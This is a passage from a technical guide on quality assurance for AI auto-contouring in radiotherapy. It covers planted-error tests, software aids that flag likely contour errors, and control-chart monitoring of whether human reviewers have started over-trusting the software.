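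The difference on the rectum is still only suggestive, because chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. The same caution applies to published comparisons between professions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), inaccurate AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy from 68% to 45% among advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) and from 64% to 58% among physicians. Advanced practice providers seem more vulnerable, but their accuracy with the inaccurate advice could plausibly have been anywhere from 22% to 70%.

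### What 8 out of 10 proves

Suppose a reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted errors. The best estimate of their detection rate is 80%, but luck has a large effect on the result of such a short test. The range of true rates that could reasonably have produced this result shows how uncertain the estimate is.

If the reviewer's true rate were 44%, the chance of finding 8 or more would be

45 × 0.44⁸ × 0.56² + 10 × 0.44⁹ × 0.56 + 0.44¹⁰

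or about 2.4%. The three terms are the chances of finding exactly 8, 9 and 10 errors. At the other end, a reviewer with a true rate of 97% would find 8 or fewer only about 3.5% of the time. If one excludes rates that would produce so extreme a result less than 2.5% of the time at either end, the remaining range runs from about 44% to 97%. This is the exact 95% confidence interval, and it narrows slowly as the test gets longer.

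| Errors found | Compatible true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

The calculation treats the errors as separate trials of equal difficulty. If 10 people review the same 10 errors, the department has 100 results but only 10 errors, so the uncertainty about other errors is larger than the last row implies.

For this reason, a short test is a poor way to decide who passes. Nealon and colleagues plan to let people use the Radiation Planning Assistant only after they find every error in a set of test plans, and to give more training to anyone who misses one. If the set contained five errors, a reviewer who normally finds 70% of errors would pass 17% of the time (0.7⁵), while one who finds 90% would fail 41% of the time. Extra training does little harm to a good reviewer who fails by chance, but a pass is weak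 evidence that a reviewer can work alone. A department can combine the result with the reviewer's own drawings of the structure, which it should already have from competence training.

### From missed errors to patients

A detection rate of 72% sounds respectable, but its meaning for patients depends on how many contours each one has and how often the software fails. If the software fails on a share *f* of contours and review removes a share *r* of the failures, the chance that a patient with *n* contours keeps at least one failure is

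1 − (1 − *f* × (1 − *r*))ⁿ

Suppose each patient has 30 structures and the software fails on 1% of them, close to the 1.2% gross failure rate that Temple and Rowbottom found for four head and neck organs. Before review, 26% of patients (1 − 0.99³⁰) have at least one failed contour. If reviewers correct 72% of the failures, 0.28% of contours remain wrong, and 8% of patients (1 − 0.9972³⁰) still have at least one.

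With the 81% removal rate from the OSAIRIS prostate cases, the figure would be about one patient in 18. A department whose only evidence was a result of 8 out of 10 would have to allow for anything from one patient in six to one in 110.

Many of the errors in these figures would not injure a patient, because the wrong contour lies too far from the target to affect the plan. Failures also tend to cluster in patients with unusual anatomy or poor scans, whereas the figures are calculated as if failures were independent. Fewer patients would therefore be affected, but some of them would have several wrong contours.

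Later checks may catch some of the remaining errors. *Quality control quantification*, an analysis of radiotherapy incidents, estimated that a physicist's plan review could detect 63% of the incidents, any other single check could detect less than half, and seven checks together could detect 97%. But some of those seven, such as measuring the radiation that passes through the patient, can confirm that the machine delivered the plan but can't reveal that somebody outlined the wrong tissue.

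A second reviewer who caught half of the remaining contour errors would reduce the figure from one patient in 12 to one in 24. To test this, the department should give the second reviewer the contours with planted errors that the first one missed. These errors are probably harder to find, so a reviewer who catches half of all planted errors may catch far less than half of these.

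## Using software to point reviewers to likely errors

Few departments can give every contour a second human reader, but software can check them all and flag contours or regions for a person to review. Some tools compare each contour with one from a second model. Others map where the first model's output was uncertain, or rank possible errors by how much they would change the dose.

### Comparing the contour with a second model's

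The department runs two independently developed programs on the same scan, measures how closely their contours of each organ agree, and flags any organ for which agreement falls below a threshold. The reasoning is that independent programs seldom make the same mistake, so a large disagreement means that at least one contour is wrong.

Rhee, Anakwenze Akinfenwa and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system*, tested this on pelvic and abdominal structures used in planning cervical cancer treatment. They used 49 scans from the MD Anderson Cancer Center and 38 from three South African hospitals. They counted a contour as an error if an oncologist or a resident judged that it needed major edits. Few contours did, so residents also drew deliberately wrong ones on the 49 MD Anderson scans, imitating the mistakes of an inexperienced person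 or a program.

Of the 11 measures tested, surface Dice with a tolerance of 1 to 3 mm worked best. Its highest accuracy ranged from 0.89 for the para-aortic lymph nodes to 0.97 for the kidneys. With a 2 mm tolerance, the average threshold was 0.54, so the check flagged a contour when less than about 54% of the two surfaces lay within 2 mm of each other.

Accuracy reflects both how many errors the software finds and how many false alarms it raises, and the balance between the two depends on the threshold. The table gives both figures for the 2 mm tolerance.

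| Structure | Most accurate threshold: errors found / good contours flagged | Stricter threshold: errors found / good contours flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Uterus and cervix | 79% / 6% | 95% / 19% |
| Lymph node CTV | 78% / 3% | 96% / 41% |
| Para-aortic nodes | 68% / 5% | 95% / 54% |
| Bladder | 79% / 3% | 95% / 28% |
| Rectum | 86% / 3% | 96% / 28% |
| Kidneys | 90% / 1% | 95% / 3% |

These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. The second model had been trained on the 49 Houston scans, so all its contours on them were acceptable, which kept false alarms low. Rhee and colleagues chose those scans to get better thresholds, and they acknowledge that this inflated the accuracy.

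A threshold of 0.54 also misses local errors. The simplified rectum contour that stopped 5 mm short had a surface Dice of 0.84, so it would pass even if the second model's contour were perfect. The Hausdorff distance depends on the single worst point, yet at its most accurate threshold it found only 22% of the rectum errors, perhaps because two acceptable contours can also lie far apart at one end.

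The comparison also fails when both programs make the same mistake, since, as *SERA* (2026) points out, a shared error can still produce a high agreement score. The two Houston programs were trained on different patients but followed the same contouring guideline. A common guideline prevents false alarms caused by different definitions of an organ. However, two programs trained mostly on ordinary chests might both draw a displaced oesophagus in its usual place. Most of the gross failures in Liverpool had causes such as surgery or dental metal, which could easily make a second program fail too. A department can check for this by running both programs on scans of the unusual patients it collected for commissioning and counting the errors they share.

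The Radiation Planning Assistant, the tool used in several of the planted-error tests, has verification models of this kind. According to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning to Improve Global Access*, they use a different network design or a different algorithm from the primary models. But the tool has only one method for drawing targets, so it can't check the most important contours against a second version.

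### Mapping where the model is uncertain

A contouring network gives each voxel a probability *p* of belonging to the organ. Software can convert this into an uncertainty score called entropy:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The score is 1 when the network assigns a probability of 0.5, falls to 0.47 at 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99, and is zero when the probability is 0 or 1. The reviewer sees the scores as colours over the scan.

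The map's accuracy depends on the probabilities, which are often too extreme. *Improving confidence in MRI-based auto-segmentation via uncertainty assessment* (Kallehauge, Ren and Lassen-Ramshad, 2026) describes overconfident predictions in anatomically ambiguous regions as an obstacle to clinical use. Developers can reduce the problem by averaging the probabilities from several versions of the network, or from slightly rotated and shifted copies of the scan. They can also divide the network's raw scores by a constant greater than 1 before converting them, which moves the probabilities towards 0.5.

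Brioso, Mondo and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net*, measured how much these corrections help. For the lymph nodes and spleen of patients preparing for a transplant, they checked how much of the tissue the network wrongly left out fell within the most uncertain part of the scan.

| Share of scan flagged | Missed target covered, single network | Missed target covered, with all three corrections |
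|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 69% | 76% |
| 1% | 72% | 92% |
| 5% | 73% | More than 99% |

Flagging more of the scan hardly helped with the single network, presumably because the network had given much of the missed tissue a probability close to zero. A reviewer relying on that map would have had no warning about roughly a quarter of the missed target tissue.

The corrected map did much better, but 1% of these scans is still a large volume. The scans cover most of the body and the air around it, so 1% is about four litres, based on their average dimensions. By a rough calculation, five sixths of that volume was correctly labelled. No reviewers used the maps in this study, so it doesn't show whether people would have found the errors inside the coloured areas.

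The best evidence on how people respond comes from Lund, Sweden. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) asked four oncologists with seven to 18 years of contouring experience to edit prostate and rectum contours for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, the oncologists edited the same original contours again with an uncertainty map.

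Three of the oncologists were 14% to 33% faster with the map, and the fourth only estimated the times. For the prostate, the map mainly reduced editing where uncertainty was low; the oncologists changed half as many voxels there as they did without it. The researchers had expected it to draw attention to uncertain areas instead. The rectum results showed no clear pattern.

The study had no independent reference contour, so the abandoned edits may have been unnecessary. In the most extreme prostate case, one oncologist's contour had a Dice of 0.91 with the software's original when edited without the map and 0.98 when edited with it, but the results don't show which version was better. Participants always edited with the map second, so familiarity with the patients may explain some of the time saved. Still, the results suggest that even experienced doctors check areas without a warning less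 closely. Participants said one drawback was that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured region.

### Ranking possible errors by their effect on dose

Dose-based tools estimate, before anyone has made a plan, which contour errors would change the dose most. Poel, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review*, built one for organs in the brain that works as follows:

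1. A network predicts the dose throughout the head from the planning scan, the target and the organ contours.
2. The software enlarges and shrinks each organ's contour by an amount typical of errors in that organ, and works out how the average and maximum doses change.
3. It compares the contour with one from an independent model.
4. It scores the results against thresholds, and flags the organ if the shapes differ too much, the dose is too sensitive to the border, or the dose is close to its limit.

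The researchers tested the tool on 507 contours from 30 patients, after introducing realistic errors into them. Of these contours, 180 were critical by the researchers' own thresholds for shape and dose. The tool flagged 173 of the critical contours (96%) and 144 others, so clinicians would still have had to review 63% of all the contours.

Seven of the 190 unflagged contours were critical, although Poel and colleagues describe unflagged contours as safe to ignore. The seven came from six patients, so the tool passed a critical contour in one patient in five. A clinic would see fewer errors than this test contained, so the tool would miss fewer there. But the errors it missed were in small organs, including an optic nerve, a lens and a cochlea, where a reviewer without specialist knowledge is also unlikely to notice them.

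Dose prediction can draw attention to an organ even when two contouring models agree on the wrong border. In the earlier chest case, it could have flagged the oesophagus simply because the contour lay beside the tumour. Its main weakness is that the prediction network works only for the kind of treatment it was trained on, which here was a single type of brain tumour treated with one technique. Somebody also has to check the target first, because an error in the target would distort the predicted dose.

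### Software that grades contours

Other tools assess a contour directly, without drawing a second one for comparison. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to label the contours on each slice of a prostate MRI scan as acceptable or in need of revision. It was right 93.9% of the time and took about 13 milliseconds per slice, which would suit online adaptive radiotherapy. In the proposed workflow, a clinician reviews any slice whose label is uncertain. However, the errors were artificial shifts and distortions of one or two 3 mm pixels, and half the test slices were deliberately given contours with errors. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't show how many flags would be false in a clinic, where most slices are contoured correctly.

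In *Image-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Quality Assurance of Organ-at-Risk Segmentations in Radiotherapy*, Dronne, Clark and colleagues (2026) use a network to reconstruct what a head and neck contour should look like, then compare the reconstruction with the contour under review. They call the method promising for showing both which organ an error affects and where the error lies.

In a November 2026 analysis from the Mayo Clinic, *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, Moon, Jiang and colleagues examined two programs that either passed a contour or sent it for review. Of 3,968 archived contours, 1,167 were empty because the contouring software had drawn nothing for an organ that was in the reference. Both programs passed all the empty contours, which made up about 76% of everything they passed.

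The programs defined errors using measurements such as dose, which can't be calculated for an organ without a contour, and they counted a missing measurement as no error. Sending every empty contour to review solved the problem, but it cut the share of contours passed from about 38% to 9%, which removed most of the apparent saving in work. The archive included output from partly trained networks, so it doesn't show how often contours go missing in practice, but the result gives departments a reason to include missing contours when they test a checking tool.

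Recent tools can find a large share of errors in tests, but much of the testing uses artificial errors or computed labels. According to *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning*, clinics still rely heavily on physicians and dosimetrists to check contours.

### The Delft study of error-detection aids

A tool can rank errors perfectly and still be unpleasant to use. In *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024) observed an oncologist and a radiotherapy technologist from a Dutch proton therapy centre. Each spent five minutes looking for errors in head and neck contours in their usual way, then five minutes using software that sorted each organ's slices by priority.

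The two clinicians each chose how much weight to give dose, the model's uncertainty and a cue labelled "error" when calculating the priority. The oncologist gave dose 65%, uncertainty 25% and error 10%. The technologist split the weight equally between dose and uncertainty and gave error none. Both found dose easier to understand and doubted the other cues. The error cue was the most accurate information on the screen, because it showed exactly where the contour differed from the one clinicians had approved. But the researchers had told the oncologist and technologist only that an automatic method produced it, so they had no reason to trust it and largely ignored it.

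Both participants found the assistance tiring and confusing. Reviewers normally scroll through neighbouring slices to build a three-dimensional picture of the organ, but the software made them jump around. The oncologist said that "jumping between slices is not logical" and worked through one list from the lowest priority up. The technologist repeatedly returned to scrolling in order. The study had only two participants, one of whom saw the same patient twice by mistake, so it can identify problems but not show how common they are.

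The researchers then simulated reviews of six organs in 42 patients. The simulated clinician took an average of 4.2 seconds to examine a slice, plus editing time that depended on the size of the error. Jumping between slices took no extra time in one version and added four seconds per slice in another.

| Order of review | Slices reviewed | Errors covered | Time, no extra delay | Time, 4 seconds extra per slice |
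|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every slice in sequence | 140 | 100% | 1,036 seconds | – |
| Slices with errors, largest first | 98 | 100% | 855 seconds | 1,233 seconds |
| Slices above the organ's dose limit, highest dose first | 96 | 68% | 659 seconds | 1,031 seconds |

Sorting slices by error saved at most three minutes, even with a perfect detector. From these figures, that saving would disappear if jumping between slices added about two seconds per slice. Sorting by dose saved more time, but partly because it left a third of the errors uncorrected. It covered only 20% of errors in the brainstem. Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues accept that skipping errors is justified only if they don't matter clinically, which the simulation didn't test. The simulation also assumed that clinicians fully correct every error on the slices they open, but the Essen physicians left most of the error uncorrected.

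The researchers suggest showing reviewers runs of neighbouring slices instead of isolated ones. For example, a tool could mark slices 41 to 54 of the oesophagus and let the reviewer scroll through them in order.

### How many flags are false

Most contours are right, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. If *p* is the share of contours with an error, *s* the share of errors the tool flags and *a* the share of good contours it flags, then

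share of flags that are false = *a*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]

Suppose a department treats 100 patients with 30 contours each, and 1% of the 3,000 contours contain a serious error. Suppose also that the tool performs on every organ as the second model in Houston did on the rectum.

| | Most accurate threshold (*s* = 0.86, *a* = 0.03) | Stricter threshold (*s* = 0.96, *a* = 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
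| Errors flagged, out of 30 | 26 | 29 |
| Errors not flagged | 4 | 1 |
| False flags | 89 | 832 |
| Share of flags that are false | 77% | 97% |

If a specialist spent two minutes on each flag, the 115 flags at the more accurate threshold would take just under four hours, and the 861 at the stricter one would take about 29 hours. Reviewing all 100 patients in full, at 20 minutes each, would take 33 hours. The stricter threshold therefore saves little specialist time compared with full review, and it catches only three more errors than the more accurate threshold.

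The error rate matters as much as the threshold. If 5% of contours were wrong, only 40% of the flags at the more accurate threshold would be false, but the software would miss 21 errors.

Whether the department gains depends on how carefully reviewers check the unflagged contours. Suppose an ordinary reviewer working alone finds 70% of the 30 errors, leaving nine. With the tool, a specialist takes over the flagged contours and corrects 90% of the errors in them. If the reviewer checks the remaining contours as carefully as before, about four errors remain. If the reviewer stops checking them, about seven remain, which is still fewer than nine.

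Under these assumptions, a tool that finds less than 78% of the errors leaves the department worse off if reviewers ignore everything it doesn't flag. In Houston, the second model found only 68% of the errors in the para-aortic nodes at its most accurate threshold. The true figure for careful reviewers may also be closer to seven than four, because the errors the tool misses may be subtle ones that people miss too.

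### Who should act on a flag

These gains depend on the flag reaching a reviewer who knows the anatomy. Rhee and colleagues planned to show users both models' contours when they differed substantially and let them select the better one. An oncologist can do this quickly, but a radiographer who has never learned to draw the para-aortic nodes has no basis for choosing, and both contours may be wrong. The radiographer may also get used to dismissing flags, since about three in four would be false even at the more accurate threshold.

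Poel and colleagues deliberately leave out any explanation of what might be wrong, because their models make mistakes and a specific explanation could bias the reviewer. A flag that gives only a location leaves a non-specialist with the same problem as before, except that she now knows to ask for help. That is valuable because a junior doctor otherwise has to feel unsure before she asks for advice, and a flag sent straight to a specialist removes that requirement.

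The department can therefore assign flags by the same rules as approvals. A flag on an organ the radiographer can't draw goes to a specialist, and the radiographer shouldn't be able to clear it. This saves scarce specialist time, since in the example a specialist would see about one flagged contour per patient instead of 30.

Showing the flags only after the reviewer has finished the usual check is safer for the unflagged contours, because no coloured areas influence where the reviewer looks during that check. The tool then works as a second check. This gives up most of the time saved, and the Lund and Delft studies didn't test it, but it suits a department that is more worried about missed errors than about speed. Rhee and colleagues likewise say that experts must still review every contour.

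A department that prefers to show flags from the start can use planted errors to measure whether the flags make reviewers miss more unflagged errors. The planted errors should include some that the tool fails to flag, and the department should compare how often reviewers find these with the tool on and off.

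## Monitoring whether reviewers are still checking

A department can run planted-error tests only occasionally. Between tests, it can measure how much reviewers change the software's contours, which takes no extra work from the reviewers. A fall in editing may be the first sign that they have stopped looking closely, but it may also mean that the software has improved or that reviewers no longer fix things that don't affect the plan.

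### Comparing the software's contour with the approved one

In Eindhoven, the Netherlands, the planning system exports every contour as soon as the contouring software has drawn it and again after an oncologist has approved the plan (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen et al., 2025, *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*). A script then compares the two versions without needing the scan, so each patient's files take up only about 3 MB.

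The simplest measure is the share of contours that reviewers leave unchanged. A contour counts as edited even if the reviewer nudged only one slice, so the department also needs to measure the size of edits. Surface Dice is a common choice, usually with a 3 mm tolerance, so it ignores smaller changes. Another is added path length, the length of approved outline that the software hadn't already drawn.

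It also helps to record where reviewers make their edits. Brouwer, Boukerroui and colleagues mapped a year of edits from 103 head and neck patients in Groningen onto a typical shape of each organ (*Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring*, 2020). If reviewers move the same part of a border by a similar amount in most patients, the software probably has a systematic error there. If they usually leave a part alone but sometimes move it a long way, either the software fails in some patients or people disagree about the border.

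The maps also showed mistakes by the radiographers. They had moved the lower end of the spinal cord contour by up to 80 mm, partly because they didn't consistently follow the guideline on where it should end. In some patients they had wrongly included the lips in the contour of the cheek lining.

### The Imperial College Healthcare audit

The largest of these audits comes from an NHS trust in London. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation*, compared the software's organ-at-risk contours with the approved ones for 1,255 patients over 18 months. About 40 oncologists, dosimetrists and physics staff had edited the software's contours.

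Across all organs, the mean surface Dice rose from 0.87 to 0.97, and the share of contours left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%. Much of this came from changes to three structures. The hospital had changed its definition of the head of the thigh bone to match the software's and had set the software to draw the spinal cord 1 mm wider, and the vendor had improved one of the heart contours. Without those structures, the mean surface Dice stayed about the same, but the unedited share still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%.

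Those two results would both make sense if reviewers mainly stopped making edits smaller than 3 mm, which surface Dice doesn't register. But the average could stay nearly flat even if they also stopped making important edits. If one contour in 100 needed a correction large enough to lower its surface Dice to 0.80, and reviewers stopped making that correction, the average would rise by only 0.002.

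Staff gave two reasons for editing less. They had come to draw organs more uniformly because the software followed the guidelines closely, and they had stopped adjusting borders where a change couldn't affect the plan. Mason and colleagues say they don't know whether the reduced editing was automation bias or a conscious decision, and that "it is likely a combination of both". They had no figures for individual reviewers and no dose calculations, either of which might have helped distinguish the two.

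The timing slightly favours the staff's account. Editing fell after about two months and then levelled off, whereas growing complacency would more likely have produced a continuing decline. But people can also decide within two months that a product is trustworthy.

The mix of patients changed as well. From the seventh month, the hospital sent simple prostate cases to different software, so the audit included fewer bladders and rectums, which reviewers edited more often than most organs. That change alone would have raised the share of contours left unedited. It can't explain the rise before the seventh month, but it is a reason for departments to track each structure separately.

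The audit also found individual problems. Unusual scores led Mason's team to a patient with transplanted kidneys, a brain patient for whom somebody had run the wrong contouring tool, and heart and airway contours that reviewers had edited incorrectly. In one two-month period, the software had outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus in five of 11 patients, and the team reported the fault to the vendor. In all the unusual cases, either staff had already corrected the software's contour or the problem had no clinical effect.

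The normal edit rate varies by site. The table compares the share of contours that reviewers left unedited in London and Eindhoven, which use different products.

| Organ | London | Eindhoven |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal canal | 83% | 88–91% |
| Lungs | 62% | 79–84% |
| Oesophagus | 39% | 30% |
| Heart | 34% | 7% |
| Brainstem | 19% | 2% |

If a hospital left a third of its heart contours unedited, its reviewers would seem careless compared with those in Eindhoven but typical compared with those in London. It is more useful to compare the hospital's rate with its own earlier figures for the same organ and software version.

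### How a control chart works

A control chart helps a department tell a real change from ordinary variation. It plots each new value in order, with a line at the usual average and a limit on either side, usually three standard deviations away. According to Image Wisely, a radiation safety campaign run by American imaging organisations, future values should fall randomly above and below the average line and stay within the limits. If the values follow a bell curve, only about one in 370 will fall outside the limits by chance.

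This detects unusually large edits well but missing edits badly. In the London audit, the rectum had a mean surface Dice of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the upper limit would be 0.96 + 3 × 0.08, or 1.20. Surface Dice can't exceed 1, so the scores of a reviewer who stopped editing rectum contours altogether would never cross that limit.

A moving mean gets round this by plotting the average of the latest *n* contours instead of each one. Averages vary less than single values, so the limits move closer to the centre:

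limits = usual average ± 3 × standard deviation ÷ √*n*

With 100 rectums in each average, the upper limit is 0.96 + 0.24 ÷ 10, or 0.984, and the average of a reviewer who had stopped editing would eventually cross it. With 30, the limit is just above 1, which no average can exceed. Each average has to cover at least 37 rectums before the chart can give a warning.

Few reviewers see that many. The London audit included 523 rectums, which is about 13 per user if divided equally among the 40 users. A whole department can collect enough cases for a chart within months, but one reviewer may need years.

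For organs that nearly always need some editing, a run of untouched contours shows much sooner that a reviewer may have stopped checking. Reviewers in London left 10% of rectum contours unedited. If that chance applied equally to every patient, a reviewer who was checking as usual would leave three in a row untouched only 0.1% of the time. This doesn't work for the spinal canal, where reviewers left 83% of contours unedited, so even ten untouched in a row would happen about 16% of the time.

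### Charts from Houston and Eindhoven

The best-known attempt to follow individual reviewers is from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. In *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software*, Nealon, Han and Kry (2024) made control charts for 500 head and neck patients whose contours came from the hospital's own software. The share of contours flagged for major edits ranged from 1% for the brain to 11% for the left optic nerve. Causes included patients in unexpected positions, departures from standard practice, and dosimetrists who disliked the software's style.

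The team then made 150 moving-mean charts for five dosimetrists. In 27 of them (18%), editing fell over time, which the researchers describe as possibly due to automation bias. They are right to be cautious, because the charts appear to cover every combination of five people, 15 structures and two measures, so one dosimetrist who became less strict about eyes could account for four of the falling charts. Some moving means will also fall by chance, and the charts don't show whether the approved contours got worse. They do give the hospital a short list of people and organs to look into.

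van Acht and colleagues in Eindhoven charted 3,093 contours from 545 sets over six months, for the whole department and not for each person. They set limits at two standard deviations, or the equivalent percentiles where the values didn't follow a bell curve, and flagged a contour if at least three of four measures fell outside. This produced 93 flags, or between three and four a week, which is a manageable number to investigate. Twelve turned out to be human errors. Only five of the 93 flags were for unusually small edits, as one would expect when so many contours already have a perfect score.

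They also used two rules to detect trends. The first flags nine values in a row on the same side of the centre line, which has about a 1 in 256 chance of happening at random in any set of nine. The second flags six values in a row that steadily rise or fall. With four measures and more than 30 structures, some false alarms are inevitable. Of the 16 shifts flagged on the charts, 12 were temporary, and the other four all concerned the upper arm bone after a software upgrade. The team found no trend it could link to automation bias, but suggested that one might be easier to see in charts for individual users.

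Tracking a reviewer's edits over time may not reveal that she never knew the anatomy. If a radiographer has never edited the AI's contour at the upper end of the rectum, her edit rate there will show no change. The department can identify her only by comparing her edits with those of colleagues who see similar patients, or by testing her ability to draw the contours herself.

### Feedback to radiographers in Cyprus

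A pilot at the German Oncology Center in Cyprus told reviewers what the monitoring had found. *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring* (Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues) followed four radiographers who edited organ contours for more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. In 13 of the 14 structures assessed, the radiographers edited less in routine work than staff had when the department commissioned the software.

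In July 2024, Doolan and colleagues showed the radiographers the interim results. Over the next ten days, the average surface Dice between one radiographer's contours and the software's fell from 0.95 to 0.66, which means the radiographer was changing much more of each contour. The team interprets this as a sign of less automation bias.

The result shows that feedback can change behaviour quickly, but it does not show that the contours improved. A score of 0.66 means that about a third of the surface lay outside the tolerance, which is a lot of editing if the software was mostly right. The radiographer may have begun to catch real errors, or may have moved acceptable borders to look careful. Ten days is also too short to know whether the change lasted or whether the patients in that period were unusually difficult.

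The pilot tested AIQUALIS, a commercial monitoring product, and two of the researchers worked for its developer, Inpictura. The distributor acknowledges on its *Product Highlights* page that a change in the charts can come from either the contouring model or automation bias.

In the Netherlands Cancer Institute study published by ESTRO, heavy editing earned marks as low as light editing. The lowest marks went to a therapist whose edits to a salivary gland under the jaw varied greatly from place to place. A reviewer this inconsistent could still have an ordinary average amount of editing.

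Commissioning is also a doubtful baseline. Reviewers in Eindhoven, too, tended to edit less in routine work than at commissioning, although the differences weren't statistically significant. Van Acht's team thinks reviewers took extra care at commissioning because their contours served as the standard for judging the software. In routine work, the hospital had told them not to spend much time on changes that wouldn't affect treatment. The team therefore based its limits on routine data. This makes comparisons fairer, but if reviewers were already over-trusting the software when the baseline was set, that over-trust will look normal on the chart. A department can reduce this risk by checking a sample of contours from the baseline period against independently drawn ones.

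### Three departments with the same edit rate

Suppose, using invented figures, that three prostate departments each review 100 rectum contours. A year ago, in each department, 30 of the software's contours had a harmless error well away from the beams, 20 had an error beside the prostate, and 50 needed no correction. Reviewers edited all 50 wrong contours. This year each department edits only 25, for different reasons.

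| | Harmless errors: made / edited | Errors beside the prostate: made / edited | Contours edited | Errors left beside the prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, a year ago | 30 / 30 | 20 / 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Better software | 15 / 15 | 10 / 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Sensible restraint | 30 / 5 | 20 / 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Over-trust | 30 / 15 | 20 / 10 | 25 | 10 |

The edit rate is identical, but in the third department ten men have a plan based on a wrong contour beside the target.

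Two inexpensive checks narrow down why reviewers are editing less. The first is to see where the remaining edits fall. In the department where reviewers have good reason to edit less, 20 of the 25 edits are beside the prostate, compared with only ten in the other two. The second is to run the current software on old scans with known results. In the first department, the new version makes fewer errors on them. In the third, the software hasn't changed, so it can't explain the drop in edits.

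A change in the edit rate will usually have more than one cause, and a steady rate can also hide a problem. If a new scanner makes the software's errors twice as common but reviewers edit no more than before, they are missing errors and the edit rate won't show it. Further measurements can help in both cases.

| Measurement | Better software | Sensible restraint | Over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind redrawing of a sample | Approved contours still close | Further off only away from the target | Further off beside the target too |
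| Dose recalculated on the redrawn contours | Little change | Little change | Wrong organ dose in some patients |
| Review time | Falls | Falls | Falls, perhaps below what a full check needs |
| Planted errors beside the target | Still found | Still found | Missed more often |

### Blind redrawing and dose

In blind redrawing, someone who knows the anatomy draws the organ on the scan without seeing the software's contour or the approved one. Arjmandi and colleagues used the same principle in their Iranian prostate study, which compared contours with those of an expert panel. The oncologists' edits improved the software's prostate and rectum contours but generally didn't make them better than hand-drawn ones. A department can limit the redrawing to the border beside the target, where errors matter most.

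The over-trusting department is more likely to find the remaining errors if it samples only contours that nobody edited. Ten contours in 100 still have an error beside the prostate, and all ten are among the 75 that nobody edited. A random sample of 20 from all 100 would include none of the ten about 9.5% of the time, compared with about 3.5% for a sample of 20 from the unedited 75. The department should still redraw a few edited contours, because reviewers who notice an error often correct too little of it.

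Two people never draw the same border identically, so some difference is normal. The concern is a gap beside the target that has grown since the baseline period. Redrawing works poorly for errors that affect only one contour in 100, since a sample of 30 would contain none 74% of the time. Planted errors, built as described earlier, are better for those.

The planner can also calculate the dose that the patient's actual plan gives to the redrawn contours and compare it with the dose reported for the approved contours. If the differences are negligible, the reviewers' limited editing was probably harmless.

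Comparing the dose to the software's contour with the dose to the approved one is a quick way to measure how much reviewers' edits mattered, but it can't show what they missed. When a reviewer leaves a contour unedited, the dose difference is zero, however wrong the contour is. An abstract from ESTRO (2026) that compared AI contours with clinical ones reports average dose differences near zero, with an interval of −2.3 to 2.9 Gy for the brainstem. If the clinical contours began as the software's, part of that agreement may come from errors nobody corrected. A difference of 2.9 Gy could also matter for a brainstem close to its dose limit.

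### Review time

Chupetlovska and colleagues recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on adjustments as well as how closely the contours agree. The department may be able to measure this time from the time stamps in the software's audit log, as proposed in another abstract from ESTRO (2026).

Time is hard to interpret by itself because people get faster with practice. In a third ESTRO abstract, clinicians edited contours in two rounds, with and without uncertainty maps. The maps made no difference to the time or the amount of editing. But between the first and second rounds, the median time per patient fell from 6.2 minutes to 3.4, and the amount of editing fell by more than half.

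Very short review times are more informative than long ones. If the log shows that a reviewer approved ten organs in 40 seconds, when even a quick look at every slice takes about ten minutes, experience cannot explain the speed. A long time may only mean that the reviewer left the patient's file open while answering the phone.

### Retesting the software

The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to retest the software at least once a year on a library of local scans on which they already know how it performs. They should gradually add cases to the library, and retest after any change to the imaging system. A new version of the software needs its own evaluation before anyone uses it on patients.

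One reason is that reviewers may not report a gradual decline. As an error slowly becomes more common, the people who see it every day get used to it, which the College calls review fatigue. A fixed library avoids this problem because the patients and the reference contours stay the same. If the oesophagus contour now ends three slices earlier on most of the old scans, the software has changed, regardless of what the reviewers have been doing.

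The department should keep the software's previous output as well as the reference contours, so that it can compare versions scan by scan. The College warns that a change in hardware, supporting software or available memory may alter the results even if the version number stays the same. A small library won't reveal rare failures, just as 20 cases don't at commissioning, so cases in which the software has already failed locally are good additions.

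An upgrade can improve the contours of one organ and worsen those of another. After the planning system was upgraded in Eindhoven, there were fewer unusual edits to the heart and more to the upper arm bone, where the moving average went outside its limits. At the same time, staff noticed in their daily work that the upper arm contours had got worse. After an upgrade, the department should therefore retest every structure in its scope of use, then update the list of known errors and tell reviewers what to look for. It should also start a new baseline for the charts, because edits to the old version's contours can't be compared fairly with edits to the new version's.

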